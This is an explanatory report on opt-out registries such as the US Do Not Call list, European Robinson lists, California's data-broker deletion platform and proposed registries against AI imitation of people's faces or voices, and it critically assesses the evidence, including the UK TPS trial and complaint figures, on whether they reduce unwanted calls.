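# Opt-out registries and automated actors: do-not-call lists, data-broker deletion and AI use of people's identities

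## What an opt-out registry is and how one is meant to work

An opt-out registry is a central list of people who refuse a certain use of their contact details, personal data or likeness. Organisations check the list before such use and exclude the people on it. Trade associations and governments have run these lists for decades, first for advertising by post, phone and e-mail, and more recently for companies that trade in personal data. The newest version of the idea covers AI systems that imitate a person's face or voice.

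A person signs up to an opt-out registry once, and the organisations it covers must then not contact them. Under the opposite arrangement, prior consent, nobody may contact a person until that person has agreed to it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, runs the National Do Not Call Registry. The registry held 258.5 million phone numbers at the end of September 2025, and nearly 10,000 organisations had subscribed to it over the preceding year, according to the FTC's *Do-Not-Call Registry Fee Extension Act of 2007 Biennial Report to Congress*. Some of the callers it covers use machines that place millions of calls automatically, and the practical question is whether a single registration can stop those calls.

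### One phone number, seven steps

Suppose a woman wants to stop sales calls to her phone number. Seven steps of an opt-out registry have to work for her: sign-up, proof that she controls the number, storage, distribution of the list to callers, suppression, complaint and penalty. Suppression means a company removes registered people from its calling list, mailing list or database before using it.

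She can sign up for free, online or by phone. Registries have made this the easiest step. When the US list opened on 27 June 2003, people registered more than 10 million numbers in four days.

The person registering must then prove that she controls the number. If she signs up by phone, she must call from that number. If she signs up online, she clicks a link in a confirmation e-mail, which proves only that she controls the e-mail address. This hardly matters for sales calls, since the worst a prankster can do is stop a stranger from getting some of them. Spain's list asks people to verify a user account. Adigital's *Reglamento del Servicio de Lista Robinson* (2019), the rulebook of the trade association that runs the list, also allows a parent, guardian or other authorised person to register a child under 14 or someone without internet access.

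The entry then has to stay accurate for years. The FTC originally planned to let registrations lapse after five years, but Congress removed the limit in February 2008, a few months before the first ones would have expired. Each month the FTC's contractor looks for numbers that one customer gave up and a phone company reassigned. It deletes a number only if neither the name nor the address on the new account matches the old one. If the woman takes 202-555-0143 to another phone company, she stays on the list. If she gives it up and a stranger gets it, the contractor deletes it, and the stranger has to register it to be protected.

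Companies that want to sell by phone must get the list themselves. A company sets up an account, and a named representative certifies that it will use the data only to obey the calling rules. It then downloads the registered numbers by area code. In its 2003 guidance for telemarketers, the FTC explained that companies would see only people's phone numbers, and that after the first download they could fetch just the additions and deletions.

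Callers also pay for access to the list. Since 1 October 2026, a year's access has cost $85 per area code, with the first five free and a maximum of $23,425 for the whole country, according to PPC Land's *Telemarketers face $85 per area code* (2026). A firm that calls twelve area codes therefore pays for seven, or $595. Charities and other exempt organisations that choose to follow the list get access free.

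The drawback of handing out the list is that every subscriber receives millions of working phone numbers. In Spain, companies query the list instead. A company submits coded versions of its customer records through an automated connection and learns whether each person is on the list and for which business sectors. It also gets a receipt. Under Adigital's *Condiciones Generales del Servicio de Lista Robinson* (2021), the company can later turn the receipt into a signed certificate to prove that it checked.

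The company then removes 202-555-0143 from its calling list. How soon it must do so depends on how often it must update its copy of the registry. In 2003 US telemarketers had to check the registry at least every three months; since 2005 they have had to use a copy no more than 31 days old. Canada also sets a 31-day limit. A new number reaches the Canadian list within 24 hours and callers then have 31 days to update their lists, so a sales call three weeks after sign-up may not break any rule, according to *About registering and who can still call you* from the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator. In Spain, registration takes full effect within two months, according to Euro Weekly News' *New laws in Spain for 2026 in fight against spam calls* (2026).

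If a sales call comes anyway, a registered person in the United States has to act again by complaining to the FTC online or by phone. Canadians who complain must give the CRTC the date of the call, their own number, and either the caller's name or a working number for the caller. The CRTC therefore advises people not to hang up on an unwanted call, because investigators cannot pursue a caller without a name or working number. Since August 2017 the FTC has also published the reported caller numbers every day, and companies that make call-blocking software use them.

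The last step is to penalize callers who break the rules. In 2003 the FTC could seek up to $11,000 for each violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised that above $50,000. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law of 1991, people can also sue callers for up to $500 a call, or $1,500 if the caller broke the rules wilfully. Canada's maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation for an individual and $15,000 for a corporation. Spain's penalties can reach €2 million for serious or repeated violations.

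### Who may still call

Some calls are still lawful after a number is registered. The US registry covers calls that sell goods or services, so charities, pollsters and political campaigns may go on calling 202-555-0143. So may companies with which the woman has an "established business relationship", which lasts for 18 months after her last purchase or payment, or three months after an inquiry or application. If she buys a mattress on 10 March 2026, the shop may call her about pillows until September 2027, and another purchase restarts the 18 months. A company may also call her if she has given it written permission.

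She can end a company's exemption by telling it to stop calling, even if she keeps buying from it. Since 2015, a seller who relies on the exemption has had to prove that the relationship exists.

The FTC found that many people do not know about this exemption and mistake permitted calls for violations, especially after a single brief purchase or when a sister company calls under a different name. For sister companies, the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, consider whether the customer would be surprised by the call and find it inconsistent with having registered. The exemption is more likely to apply when the two companies have similar names and products.

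Canada has similar exemptions, including the 18 months for customers. Exempt telemarketers there must keep their own do-not-call lists and add a person within 14 days of a request. Survey and polling firms don't have to keep one, so Canadians who want no more polls have no list that pollsters must respect. Besides letting some calls through, exemptions leave registered people guessing whether to complain, because they usually cannot tell whether a caller broke the law or used an exemption.

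### Four families of registry

Do-not-call lists are registries of phone numbers, usually set up by law, that telemarketers may not call. The United States, Canada, Australia and Singapore all have them. Some registries cover more than phone calls. Colombia's originally covered text messages, and a law nicknamed "Dejen de Fregar" (roughly, "stop pestering") extended it to phone calls, e-mail and messages sent through apps, according to the country's communications regulator, the CRC (2026). Every business that sells goods or services in Colombia must now check the registry before contacting registered consumers.

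Robinson lists are the European counterpart, for people who refuse direct marketing by post, phone or other channels. They are named after Robinson Crusoe, the castaway, because advertisers could not have reached him on his island. The direct-marketing industry started many of the lists, and national bodies run them. *Sustaining Robinson lists* (2021), a statement from FEDMA, the European direct-marketing federation, links them to opt-out rules for telemarketing and addressed mail, which let a company advertise until the person objects.

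Robinson lists vary a good deal in how binding they are. Germany's list for postal advertising binds only the companies that belong to the direct-marketing association DDV. An entry lasts five years and does not apply to companies where the person is or was a customer, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Was Sie gegen unerwünschte Werbung tun können* (2020), a leaflet from a state data-protection authority. People can also choose which industries to refuse (tuenews, 2026).

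Spain's list started in much the same way, as a voluntary scheme of catalogue and direct-marketing firms in 1993. It covered only post, and people joined by mailing in a form that staff typed into a file. A 2007 decree required advertisers to consult the list, and in 2009 it gained a website and began to cover phone, e-mail and text messages. Adigital's *Adaptación del Servicio de Lista Robinson al RGPD* (2018) reports that the list grew from about 530,000 people in February 2018 to more than 760,000 by mid-November, after a new website opened and new European data-protection rules took effect. According to Euro Weekly News, Spain's data-protection authority has fined companies that ignored the list or made unauthorised calls, in several cases €5,000 or more.

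Data-broker deletion laws cover companies that sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Most people could not name one of these companies, so they don't know where to send an objection. California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) sends one person's deletion request to every registered data broker. The request covers holding and selling data as well as making contact, so records are erased instead of just suppressed. A false request does more harm than it would on a do-not-call list, because it erases someone else's records.

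Identity registries would cover the use of a person's name, face, voice or likeness by AI systems. They are mainly aimed at digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. They differ from the older kinds of registry in matching and timing. A phone number is either on the list or not, while a generated face only resembles a registered one to some degree, and thousands of people may share a name. Telemarketers can remove registered numbers from their calling lists overnight, before anyone dials, but a generative model receives a user's instruction moments before it produces a picture or a voice. The check would have to run on every request at that point, earlier on the material developers use to train the model, or later when someone uploads the result.

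### Compliant and non-compliant actors

The seven steps work as intended only if the caller means to obey or expects trouble for not obeying. Other callers ignore the registry, hide their identity or operate beyond the law's reach. The CRTC tells Canadians that its list will not necessarily prevent fraudulent calls. Someone who calls strangers to steal their savings is already committing a far worse offence than dialling a registered number, so the list is unlikely to deter them.

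Some businesses invent a justification for calling people on a do-not-call list. The FTC describes firms that treated a sweepstakes entry form as a business relationship, and "consent farms", websites that use free prizes or job offers to trick visitors into agreeing to calls from dozens or even hundreds of other companies. US rules allow neither practice, but a company that buys phone numbers from a consent farm can claim it had permission, and it takes an investigation to show otherwise.

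Whether a call complies with an opt-out registry has little to do with whether a machine places it. An automated actor is any system that contacts people, collects data or generates content with little human work per case, such as a robodialler (a machine that dials numbers in bulk), a web crawler or a generative model. A robodialler's operator decides whether to remove registered numbers from its call list. Automation makes compliance easier for operators who want to comply. In 2003 the FTC estimated that downloading a full list of 40 million numbers would take almost eight hours by modem. Today a Spanish company can connect its customer database to the Robinson list and check every record automatically.

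For an operator who does not want to comply, automation changes the sums. Breaking the rules pays when

g > c + p × F

where g is the average income from a call, c is the cost of making it, p is the chance that the call ends in a penalty, and F is the penalty that the authorities can actually collect. Take some invented figures, with F at $50,000. If a human caller costs $1 a call and brings in $1.05, a one-in-a-million chance of the penalty wipes out the profit. If a recorded message costs one cent and brings in only 20 cents, because people buy less from a recording, the chance has to be about one in 260,000. The enforcer must catch the machine's operator roughly four times as often per call, and the machine makes vastly more calls.

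The number of actors also matters because it affects p. Cheap internet calling lets people place bulk calls from anywhere in the world, so more of them can afford to start. If the number of offenders grows tenfold and an agency's staff stays the same size, the agency will reach each offender about a tenth as often.

Hiding lowers p further, and sometimes F too. The FTC lists spoofing, which is faking the number a call appears to come from, among the main reasons it struggles to find illegal callers. A fine that nobody can collect from a caller abroad counts as zero in the formula, whatever the statute allows. Hiding can be even easier for people who use AI to imitate someone. A person who clones a voice at home with an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, doesn't have to deal with the model's developer or a phone company until they use the result.

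## How to measure whether a registry works

Suppose a woman gets ten sales calls in the month before she joins a do-not-call list and four in a month soon afterwards. The registry may not have caused the whole drop, because a company may have finished its campaign or she may have signed up after an unusually bad month. The effect of registering is the difference between the four calls she got and the number she would have got in that same month off the list, which nobody can observe. Officials and researchers have tried to estimate this effect using sign-up counts, complaints, surveys of what people remember, and experiments.

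### Sign-up counts

The FTC's *Annual Report to Congress for FY 2003 and 2004* (2005) lists the agency's three measures of success for the US registry: a working system in 2003, the capacity to enrol about 60 million numbers in the first year, and fewer unwanted calls to the people who signed up. The system opened on time and held 62 million numbers after a year. That was an administrative feat, but enrolment doesn't show whether unwanted calls fell. People sign up because they dislike sales calls and have heard of the list, so a registry that every caller ignored could have filled just as fast in its first few weeks.

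The number of registrations gets harder to interpret as a registry ages. US registrations no longer expire, so the total can keep rising after people have stopped expecting the list to work. The total also depends on who hears about the list. People on it in early 2004 were more likely than others to be white, middle-aged or older and college-educated, according to an Associated Press poll reported in *Hold the phone* (Lester 2004). A count of people who use California's DROP would also be a weak measure, because it would not show how many records the brokers erased.

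The FTC aimed to cut the number of calls by about 80%, because Missouri had reported a similar drop from its own state list. Missouri's figure was anecdotal, according to *Telemarketing* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FTC could not check its own result either, because nobody had counted the calls people received before the registry opened.

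### Complaints

The FTC used complaints to judge compliance with the Do Not Call Registry. In February 2004 it announced that people had registered more than 55 million numbers and filed 150,409 complaints in 2003, and its chairman praised the industry's "exceptional compliance". By the end of September 2004 it had received 579,856 complaints, still fewer than one for every 100 registered numbers, and it drew the same conclusion about compliance.

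That percentage looks tiny partly because it divides complaints by phone numbers, although compliance should be measured per call. In a survey that the FTC relied on, registered people reported about six telemarketing calls a month. For 60 million numbers, that makes about 4.3 billion calls a year, or one complaint for every 7,500 calls. Many of the calls were exempt, so violations may have been rare. But if one call in twenty had been illegal, there would have been more than 200 million violations, and the same number of complaints would mean that people reported only about one violation in 370. GAO also noted that a low count can come from complacency or from reluctance to spend time on a complaint.

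Other complaints concern calls that broke no rule. The FCC closed 54 investigations for that reason.

The FTC was also reassured that complaints were spread across many companies. By June 2004 people had named more than 130,000 companies, and only about 200 had drawn 100 or more complaints. However, the FTC's database counted each spelling of a name as a separate company, and a firm that gave a different name on every call would have produced the same spread. Complaints help investigators choose whom to pursue, but neither a low count nor a rising one reliably shows whether the registry works. The rise in US complaints since 2009 is as hard to interpret as the low count of 2004, because the list has grown so much.

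### Surveys of what people remember

Polls in early 2004 asked Americans whether the registry had worked for them. In January Harris Interactive questioned nearly 3,400 adults online. Of those on the list, 25% said they had received no telemarketing calls since joining and 67% said they had received fewer. The FTC publicised the combined figure of 92%. In February an Associated Press poll of 1,000 adults, about 500 of them on the list, put the share with fewer calls at 74%. With a sample of that size, chance accounts for roughly four points either way, so most of the 18-point gap between the polls must come from whom the pollsters reached and how they worded the question.

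The best-known figure comes from the third poll. Customer Care Alliance telephoned about 850 adults between February and April 2004 and asked those on the registry to estimate how many calls they received before and after signing up. They estimated about 30 a month before and 6 after, an 80% drop, which the FTC described as exactly what it had predicted in court.

The same survey found that people off the list received 22 calls a month. Registered people were getting 73% fewer. Neither percentage is reliable, because the earlier one relies on registered people's memory of getting 30 calls a month before they signed up, and the 73% compares them with different people. Since 30 is higher than 22, either the people who signed up had been getting more calls than those who didn't, in which case some of their drop might have happened anyway, or they remembered more calls than they had received.

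GAO also objected that only 20% of the people Customer Care Alliance approached took part, and that those who did were older and better off than the population. Its interviewers read out a list of prohibited calls that wrongly included calls from charities. Over 80% of the registered respondents had joined the registry more than three months earlier, and GAO thought they were unlikely to remember how many calls a month they received that far back. Harris surveyed its own panel of computer users instead of a random sample, so GAO could not tell how well the answers represented the country.

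The FTC replied that before-and-after measurement is difficult when nobody collected data beforehand. It argued that it is reasonable to infer that the registry works when consumers, the media and pollsters all report an improvement and no evidence points the other way. This argument is persuasive about the direction of the change, since people are unlikely to misremember six calls as thirty. But it does not support the 80% figure, because polls that rely on memory share the same flaw, and agreement between them does not remove it.

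Surveys like these also become less reliable with time, because people have to compare today's calls with those from longer and longer ago. *Combatting nuisance calls and texts*, a study for the British debt charity StepChange, gives the results of surveys that Canada ran every year from 2009 to 2012. Whether the Canadian list seemed to be holding up or slipping depends on which answers are added together. The combined share who reported fewer calls or none was 80% in 2009 and 78% in 2012, but the share who noticed a marked drop fell from 50% to 42%, and the share who reported more calls than before rose from 13% to 18%.

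### The UK trial

An experiment uses a second group of people to estimate the missing number. The best-documented experiment on a do-not-call list tested Britain's Telephone Preference Service (TPS). Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, commissioned it from the polling firm Ipsos MORI.

In October 2013 Ipsos MORI recruited 2,183 people by phone. In November 1,092 of them returned a diary of the unwanted calls they had received over four weeks. The firm split these people at random into two similar halves and added one half to the Telephone Preference Service (TPS). Ofcom's *Measuring the effectiveness of the Telephone Preference Service* (2014) reports that everyone had agreed they might be added, but nobody learned which half they were in until the end. In March 2014, 782 people, 391 from each half, returned a second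 four-week diary. The averages below are calls per person over four weeks, from Ipsos MORI's *Telephone preference service* (2014). The last column is recalculated from those averages.

| | Registered group | Control group | Published cut | Cut by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live sales calls | 4.2 to 2.5 (−41%) | 4.1 to 3.7 (−10%) | 31% | 34% |
| All nuisance calls | 11.9 to 5.8 (−51%) | 11.9 to 10.0 (−16%) | 35% | 42% |

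Live sales calls fell by 41% in the registered group and by 10% in an unregistered control group, so Ipsos MORI subtracted the second figure from the first and published a reduction of 31%. Registering prevented about 1.3 calls per person over four weeks.

Besides subtracting percentages, another way to calculate the registry's effect is to compare the calls the registered group received with the calls it would have received had it followed the control group's trend. On that trend, it would have received 4.2 × (3.7 ÷ 4.1), or about 3.8 calls per person in March. It received 2.5, a reduction of 1.3, or 34%. The published 31% is the same 1.3 as a share of November's 4.2. The 34% is a better estimate of the share of a person's calls that the registry stops, because it compares the reduction with the calls that would otherwise have come.

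The two methods' results differ more when the control group's drop is larger. For all nuisance calls, which include silent calls, abandoned calls and recorded messages, subtraction gives 35% and the ratio gives 42%. In an extreme case, if calls fell 50% in the control group and 75% in the registered group, subtraction would give 25% even though the registry had stopped half of the calls still being made.

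Subtracting the control group's drop also matters when comparing studies. StepChange compared the 35% reduction with research from 2006 and 2008 that had found unwanted calls cut by half, and suggested that the TPS was becoming less effective. That holds only if the earlier researchers also subtracted a control group's drop. If they only compared calls before and after registration, the matching figure for 2014 is 51%, and the TPS was as effective as before.

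Averages also don't show how much results varied between people. In March, 45% of the registered group had no live sales calls, against 26% of the control group. With 391 people in each group, the margin of error on that 19-point gap is about seven points either way, so the TPS clearly had an effect. But 46% of registered people still had a live sales call from a company they did not recall giving permission to call them. Some of those calls were probably lawful because, as Ofcom pointed out, people tick consent boxes without noticing.

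### Odd results and missing diaries

In March, the trial's registered group received 0.9 recorded sales messages each, 71% fewer than the control group's 3.1. Recorded messages made up more than half of the March difference between the groups, 2.2 of 4.2 calls. This is surprising because the TPS exists to stop live calls. European rules already required the recipient's prior consent for recorded messages, so a firm that sent them to strangers was breaking the law whether or not a number was on the TPS, and seems unlikely to have checked the list.

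Ipsos MORI's slides give figures for recorded messages in March only, so the two groups might have differed from the start. The figures for calls about payment protection insurance (a kind of loan insurance) claims, which made up many of the unwanted calls, make that less likely. In November both groups averaged 1.6 of these calls. In March the registered group averaged 0.5 and the control group 1.5. Live calls account for only about a fifth of the March difference, so recorded messages probably account for most of the rest. Registered people may have received fewer recorded messages because the senders used lists already checked against the TPS, though the trial could not test this. The drop in recorded messages is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the drop in live calls, which has a proper baseline.

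Half of the recruits never returned a first diary. They left before the random split, so their absence could not favour either group, but it made the trial less typical of the country. The share of people aged 55 and over rose from 37% of recruits to 49% of those who finished, while the share aged 16 to 34 fell from 27% to 18%. The 310 people who returned the first diary but not the second are a bigger concern. If registered people who were still getting a lot of calls gave up out of frustration, the registered group's average would have dropped for a reason unrelated to the TPS. The groups ended up the same size, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

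Diaries are better than memory because people write down each call as it comes, but they still miss calls when they are out, and they get bored. If everyone had recorded only half of their calls, the averages would be halved but the 34% figure would not change. Keeping the groups secret protects this comparison, because people who knew they were on the list might have watched more closely for violations, or expected fewer calls and stopped writing them down. Boredom may also explain part of the control group's drop between November and March.

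That drop was largest among the people who had been getting the most calls. Control group members who recorded eleven or more live sales calls in November averaged 15.9 that month and 10.7 in March, a third fewer, though they were not on any new list. Those who had recorded between one and five nuisance calls of all kinds received 19% more in March. Unusually bad or quiet months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. People are most likely to join a do-not-call list after a bad month, so a before-and-after survey overstates the registry's effect by including calls that would have stopped anyway.

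### Two smaller experiments

Randomly assigning people to groups does not help much if researchers then fail to compare the groups. Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, tested opt-outs on American websites that offer health-insurance quotes and sell visitors' details to insurance agents. They invented 105 people, each with a new phone number, and entered each one on a different website. On the fourth day they split them at random into three groups. For one group they called the websites' opt-out numbers and added the phones to the US do-not-call registry. For another they opted out by e-mail, and for the third they did nothing.

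Over the 60 days of monitoring, calls to the phone group fell significantly and calls to the other two groups did not. The paper concludes that opting out by phone helps the most, but a significant drop in only one group does not show that the groups differ. A direct comparison of the phone group with the group that did nothing found no significant difference in calls. From the period before the opt-outs to the final week, the gap between those two groups changed by +5.07 calls a day, which by the paper's own formula means that the phone group did worse than the group that did nothing.

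Even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to the registry, because the phone group got two treatments at once. The websites' consent text can also override a registration, so the study tested a do-not-call list under the worst conditions for one. Calls were also spread very unevenly, with 27 of the 105 numbers receiving none and the others averaging 87 each. With about 35 numbers in a group, a few that get many calls can decide the outcome.

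Small size was also the weakness of a Singapore trial that Png and Khoo planned in *DNC Registry*. They meant to recruit around 120 university students, register a random half from 1 March 2014, and have everyone log sales calls and texts online from December 2013 to May 2014. That would give three months of baseline data, compared with four weeks in the UK trial, and an online log is easier to keep than a paper diary. But with 60 students in each group, a difference like the one in the UK trial, where 45% of one group and 26% of the other received no calls, would have a margin of error of about 17 points and be barely distinguishable from chance.

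### Calls that move to other people

A trial can accurately measure how much a registry helps registered people and still be wrong about its effect on the whole population. Suppose a town has 1,000 phones and telemarketers make 10,000 calls a month, spread evenly. Then 400 people join a list that every caller obeys, so each of them goes from ten calls a month to none. If the telemarketers don't replace those calls, the town gets 6,000 calls a month. If they call the other 600 people instead, the town still gets 10,000, and each unregistered person gets almost 17.

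*Privacy and Marketing Externalities* (Goh, Hui and Png, 2015) looked for signs of this shift in the early months of the US registry. Registrations made by the end of August 2003 took effect on 1 October, and later ones after three months. So telemarketers lost the first wave of numbers all at once on 1 October, a date that no individual had chosen. People who had not registered had no reason to notice a change unless telemarketers began calling them more.

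In the study, local markets with a larger first wave also had more sign-ups after 1 October, with 3.1% more registrations for each 1% increase in the first wave. The effect was stronger in bigger markets and in those with a wider mix of education levels or races. The pattern could also arise because people copy their neighbours, or because they live in places where everyone hates sales calls. According to the study's tests, neither explanation accounted for it.

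*Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?*, a blog post by Hui (2014), recounts a possible explanation in which the do-not-call list sorted people. In this account, those who signed up first were the least interested in offers, so the people left over were better prospects and calling them became more profitable. Telemarketers called them more, and some of them got fed up and registered too. Hui adds that a do-not-call list may therefore help marketers.

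The study's main weakness is that it had data on registrations but not on calls. Its abstract says only that the effect was "possibly" due to more calls. *Direct Marketing Regulation*, a summary of Hui's work by his university, HKUST in Hong Kong, is less careful and treats the increase in unwanted calls to unregistered people as established. The sign-up pattern is good evidence that early registrations affected other people, but it is still an inference, though a plausible one, that extra calls were the cause.

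A trial as small as the British one cannot show whether a registry prevents calls or diverts them to other people. Registration saved the 391 people in the registered group about 500 live calls over four weeks. If the callers had dialled other people instead, those calls would have been spread over millions of phones, and too few would have reached the control group to detect. Many people outside the trial were also already on the TPS. If their registrations had diverted calls to unregistered people, part of the measured benefit of registering came from avoiding those diverted calls.

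The trial measured what happens when one more person joins, which is enough for someone deciding whether to sign up. A regulator deciding whether to have a list also needs to know whether the calls stop or move to people who aren't on it. To find out, the regulator would have to vary registration by place, for example by promoting the list heavily in some randomly chosen towns, and then count the calls to people in those towns who didn't join.

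### A checklist for claims that a registry works

These questions apply to phone number lists, deletion platforms and face registries. A claim that fails the first two questions isn't worth testing on the others.

1. What did somebody count? It should be the thing that people signed up to avoid, such as calls received, records still on sale or fake images in circulation. Registrations and complaints are no substitute.
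2. What would have happened without the registry? Look for a comparison group, ideally one chosen by lot. If people chose for themselves whether to register, expect them to differ from those who did not, and expect some of them to have joined at their worst moment.
3. What is the percentage a percentage of? Ask for the averages before and after in both groups, and redo the sum as a ratio.
4. Which actors and uses does the count include? Calls that the registry allows make it look weaker than it is. A cut in something it was never meant to stop needs an explanation before anyone adds it to the total.
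5. Did people write things down at the time, and did they know whether they were registered?
6. Who left before the end, and did they leave before or after the groups were formed?
7. Is there a margin of error for the difference between the groups? A trend within one group does not answer this.
8. Did anything else change at the same time, such as a call blocker, a new law or a direct request to the company?
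9. What happened to people who did not register? If nobody looked, the claim covers registered people only.
10. How old is the result? The British figures describe the companies that were calling people in the winter of 2013 to 2014, and a different mix of obedient and disobedient callers would give a different percentage with the same list.

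## How much a registry can achieve when some callers ignore it

How much a registry cuts sales calls, about a third in the British trial, depends on the mix of callers. To see what happens when the mix changes, split the calls that still reach a registered person into three parts:

calls remaining = exempt calls + compliant callers' mistakes + all calls by non-compliant callers

People on a do-not-call list can still get three kinds of sales or solicitation calls. Some are exempt calls from charities, pollsters, political campaigns and companies the person recently dealt with. Others are mistakes by firms that mean to obey but use an out-of-date list or fail to match a number. The rest come from callers who never check the list, and adding more numbers to it doesn't reduce these calls.

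In an invented example, a woman gets 100 sales calls a month, 80 from callers who will obey the list and 20 from callers who won't. If the list has no exemptions and the callers who obey it make no mistakes, registering cuts her calls to 20 a month. If the callers who ignore the list then make five times as many calls, she gets 100 again, even though every lawful caller is obeying it.

The list still stops 80 of the 180 calls a month she would now get without it. But that is only 44% of them, down from 80%, and she can't see the calls it stops, so she will probably conclude that it has stopped working.

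If callers who comply with a registry make a share s of all calls, the remaining callers cancel the reduction once they multiply their own calls by 1/(1 − s). That factor is 20 if s is 95%, 5 if s is 80%, and 1.5 if s is one third. A registry can achieve the most where nearly all callers are identifiable businesses.

Exemptions and mistakes reduce the gain from the start. If 10 of the 80 calls are exempt, and compliant callers make 2% of the other 70 by mistake, the woman still gets 10 + 1.4 + 20, or about 31 calls.

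In the model, the list has no influence on the people who ignore it, which is probably too simple. With fewer lawful calls coming in, she might answer the phone more often, which would help fraudsters. Or she might learn that most unexpected sales calls are now dubious and stop answering. Before she registered, one call in five came from someone who ignores lists, and afterwards 20 out of 31 do. That gives her a good reason to hang up on sellers she doesn't know, a benefit that counting calls doesn't measure.

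### The US record

The US registry grew from 52 million numbers in September 2003 to 258.5 million in September 2025. Robocall complaints rose and fell with no obvious connection to the size of the list. The FTC received about 63,000 a month in late 2009, more than 375,000 a month in fiscal year 2017, about 92,000 a month in 2024 and 133,000 a month in 2025.

Registration could have done little to limit these numbers, because a sales robocall is illegal without the recipient's written permission, whether or not the recipient is on the list. Anyone who makes one without permission is already ignoring a stricter rule. Robocall complaints are therefore a rough guide to the model's non-compliant callers. If the invented 80/20 split were right, and calls from those callers had risen nearly sixfold between 2009 and 2017, as complaints did, registered people would have ended up with more calls than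 before they joined.

Complaints about live callers are more informative about the registry, because the FTC accepts one only after checking that the person's number is registered. *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (FTC, 2025) has the latest annual figures, which cover the year to September 2025.

| Year to September | Registered numbers | Robocall complaints | Live-caller complaints | Organisations using the list |
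|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 244.3 million | 3.43 million | 1.10 million | 12,107 |
| 2022 | 246.8 million | 1.84 million | 0.89 million | 11,185 |
| 2023 | 249.5 million | 1.16 million | 0.73 million | 10,347 |
| 2024 | 253.7 million | 1.10 million | 0.76 million | 9,418 |
| 2025 | 258.5 million | 1.60 million | 0.80 million | 9,725 |

The FTC received 2.6 million complaints in 2025, including those that didn't specify a call type, or about one for every 100 registered numbers. That is close to the ratio the FTC took as a sign of good compliance in 2004, though few people would say their phones are as quiet now as they were then.

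Complaints about unwanted calls were about 48% lower than in 2021, but the FTC's press release about the data book described this as a fall in the calls themselves. Estimates of actual calls don't show a similar fall. YouMail, a company that makes a call-blocking app, estimates that annual US robocalls stayed between about 50 billion and 55 billion for five years, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

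Unwanted calls don't seem to have halved, although these totals alone can't rule that out because they include calls that people want, such as payment reminders. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from US PIRG, a consumer group, that show robocalls rising for three years to a monthly average of 2.56 billion in 2025, the highest since 2019. YouMail's total averages about 4.4 billion a month, so the lower figure probably covers only telemarketing and scam calls. If so, unwanted calls were rising in 2023 and 2024 while complaints were still falling, most likely because people complained about a smaller share of them.

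Robocalls rose gradually during 2026. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports a daily average of 141.8 million, and the monthly total rose to 4.35 billion in July. But the total for the 12 months to July was 48.7 billion, the lowest 12-month total since September 2022, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 2.13 billion of the July calls, nearly half.

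That last figure can't be compared with those from before May 2026, because YouMail (2026) changed how it classifies calls that month. It had treated "snowshoeing", in which a caller uses tens of thousands of different numbers so that no single one attracts attention, as a strong sign of a scammer or a shady telemarketer. In May it began to give the tactic less weight. Its estimate of telemarketing and scam calls fell 24% that month, while its estimate of ordinary notifications rose 48%. Much of that change must have come from relabelling, so even a company with a huge sample of calls has trouble telling which part of the model a call belongs to.

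### Is it mainly an American problem?

Complaint figures from different countries are hard to compare because agencies collect them in different ways. Altwlkany and colleagues, who work for the communications company Infobip, instead used a phone honeypot, a set of numbers that nobody uses for ordinary calls. Anyone who rings them is probably dialling in bulk. They had about 12,000 US numbers available at a time and about 102,000 in other countries, and ran the system between June 2025 and February 2026, with two breaks.

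Most of the time the system rejected each call and logged the time and the number displayed. In other periods it answered and played a warning that it was recording. The researchers dropped any caller number that appeared only once, since a real person might have misdialled. That left 8.7 million rejected calls to numbers in 65 countries, 95.1% of them to the United States. Each available US number received about 693 calls, about 163 times the 4.25 received by each number elsewhere.

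The study reports a US rate of 2.6 calls a day, but that is too low because it includes the days when the honeypot was switched off, about 87 of the 254. Over the remaining days, the rate is at least four calls a day.

The size of the ratio is less certain. The system logged calls to 240,163 different US numbers, about 20 times as many as it had at any one time, so numbers must have passed through it quickly. Some may still have received unwanted calls because of their previous owners. The foreign average also covers very uneven numbers of calls. Britain received half of the calls outside the United States, and more than 90% of the foreign numbers received no calls that the study counted. Still, the ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100 to make the US and foreign averages equal, so the finding that Americans get far more robocalls is solid.

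People in other countries still get many unwanted calls. The study cites a report by the call-screening company Hiya that Brazilians receive an average of 28 spam calls a month, and notes that Italian phone companies reject 7.5 million calls a day from abroad that are disguised as Italian ones. These figures include other unwanted calls as well as robocalls, so they can't be compared directly with the honeypot's.

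Altwlkany and colleagues also found that only 119 caller numbers appeared in both the US and the foreign records, and concluded that separate operations target the two. The small overlap is weak evidence for this, because even a single operator would show different numbers in different countries if it faked local ones. In 89.9% of the calls, the displayed number was from the same country as the person being called, a sign that callers do fake local numbers to get people to answer.

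The honeypot can't be used to explain why Americans get so many more calls. The United States has both the most robocalls and a national registry. This isn't evidence that the registry attracts robocalls, but it does suggest that a very large number of callers can ignore a very large registry.

### Why ignoring the list became cheap

Breaking the rules is profitable when a call earns more than its cost plus the expected penalty. Internet calling and automatic dialling have cut the cost, and caller ID spoofing has cut the chance of a penalty.

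Automated dialing lowers the cost of each conversation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a salesman earns $15 an hour, dials 60 numbers in that time and gets four answers. Each conversation costs $3.75 in wages. Altwlkany and colleagues point out that unanswered calls are free, so if a machine dials the same 60 numbers and it costs a cent to play a message to someone who answers, the operator pays four cents in total. At that price the operator can afford to call nearly everyone, including people on the registry.

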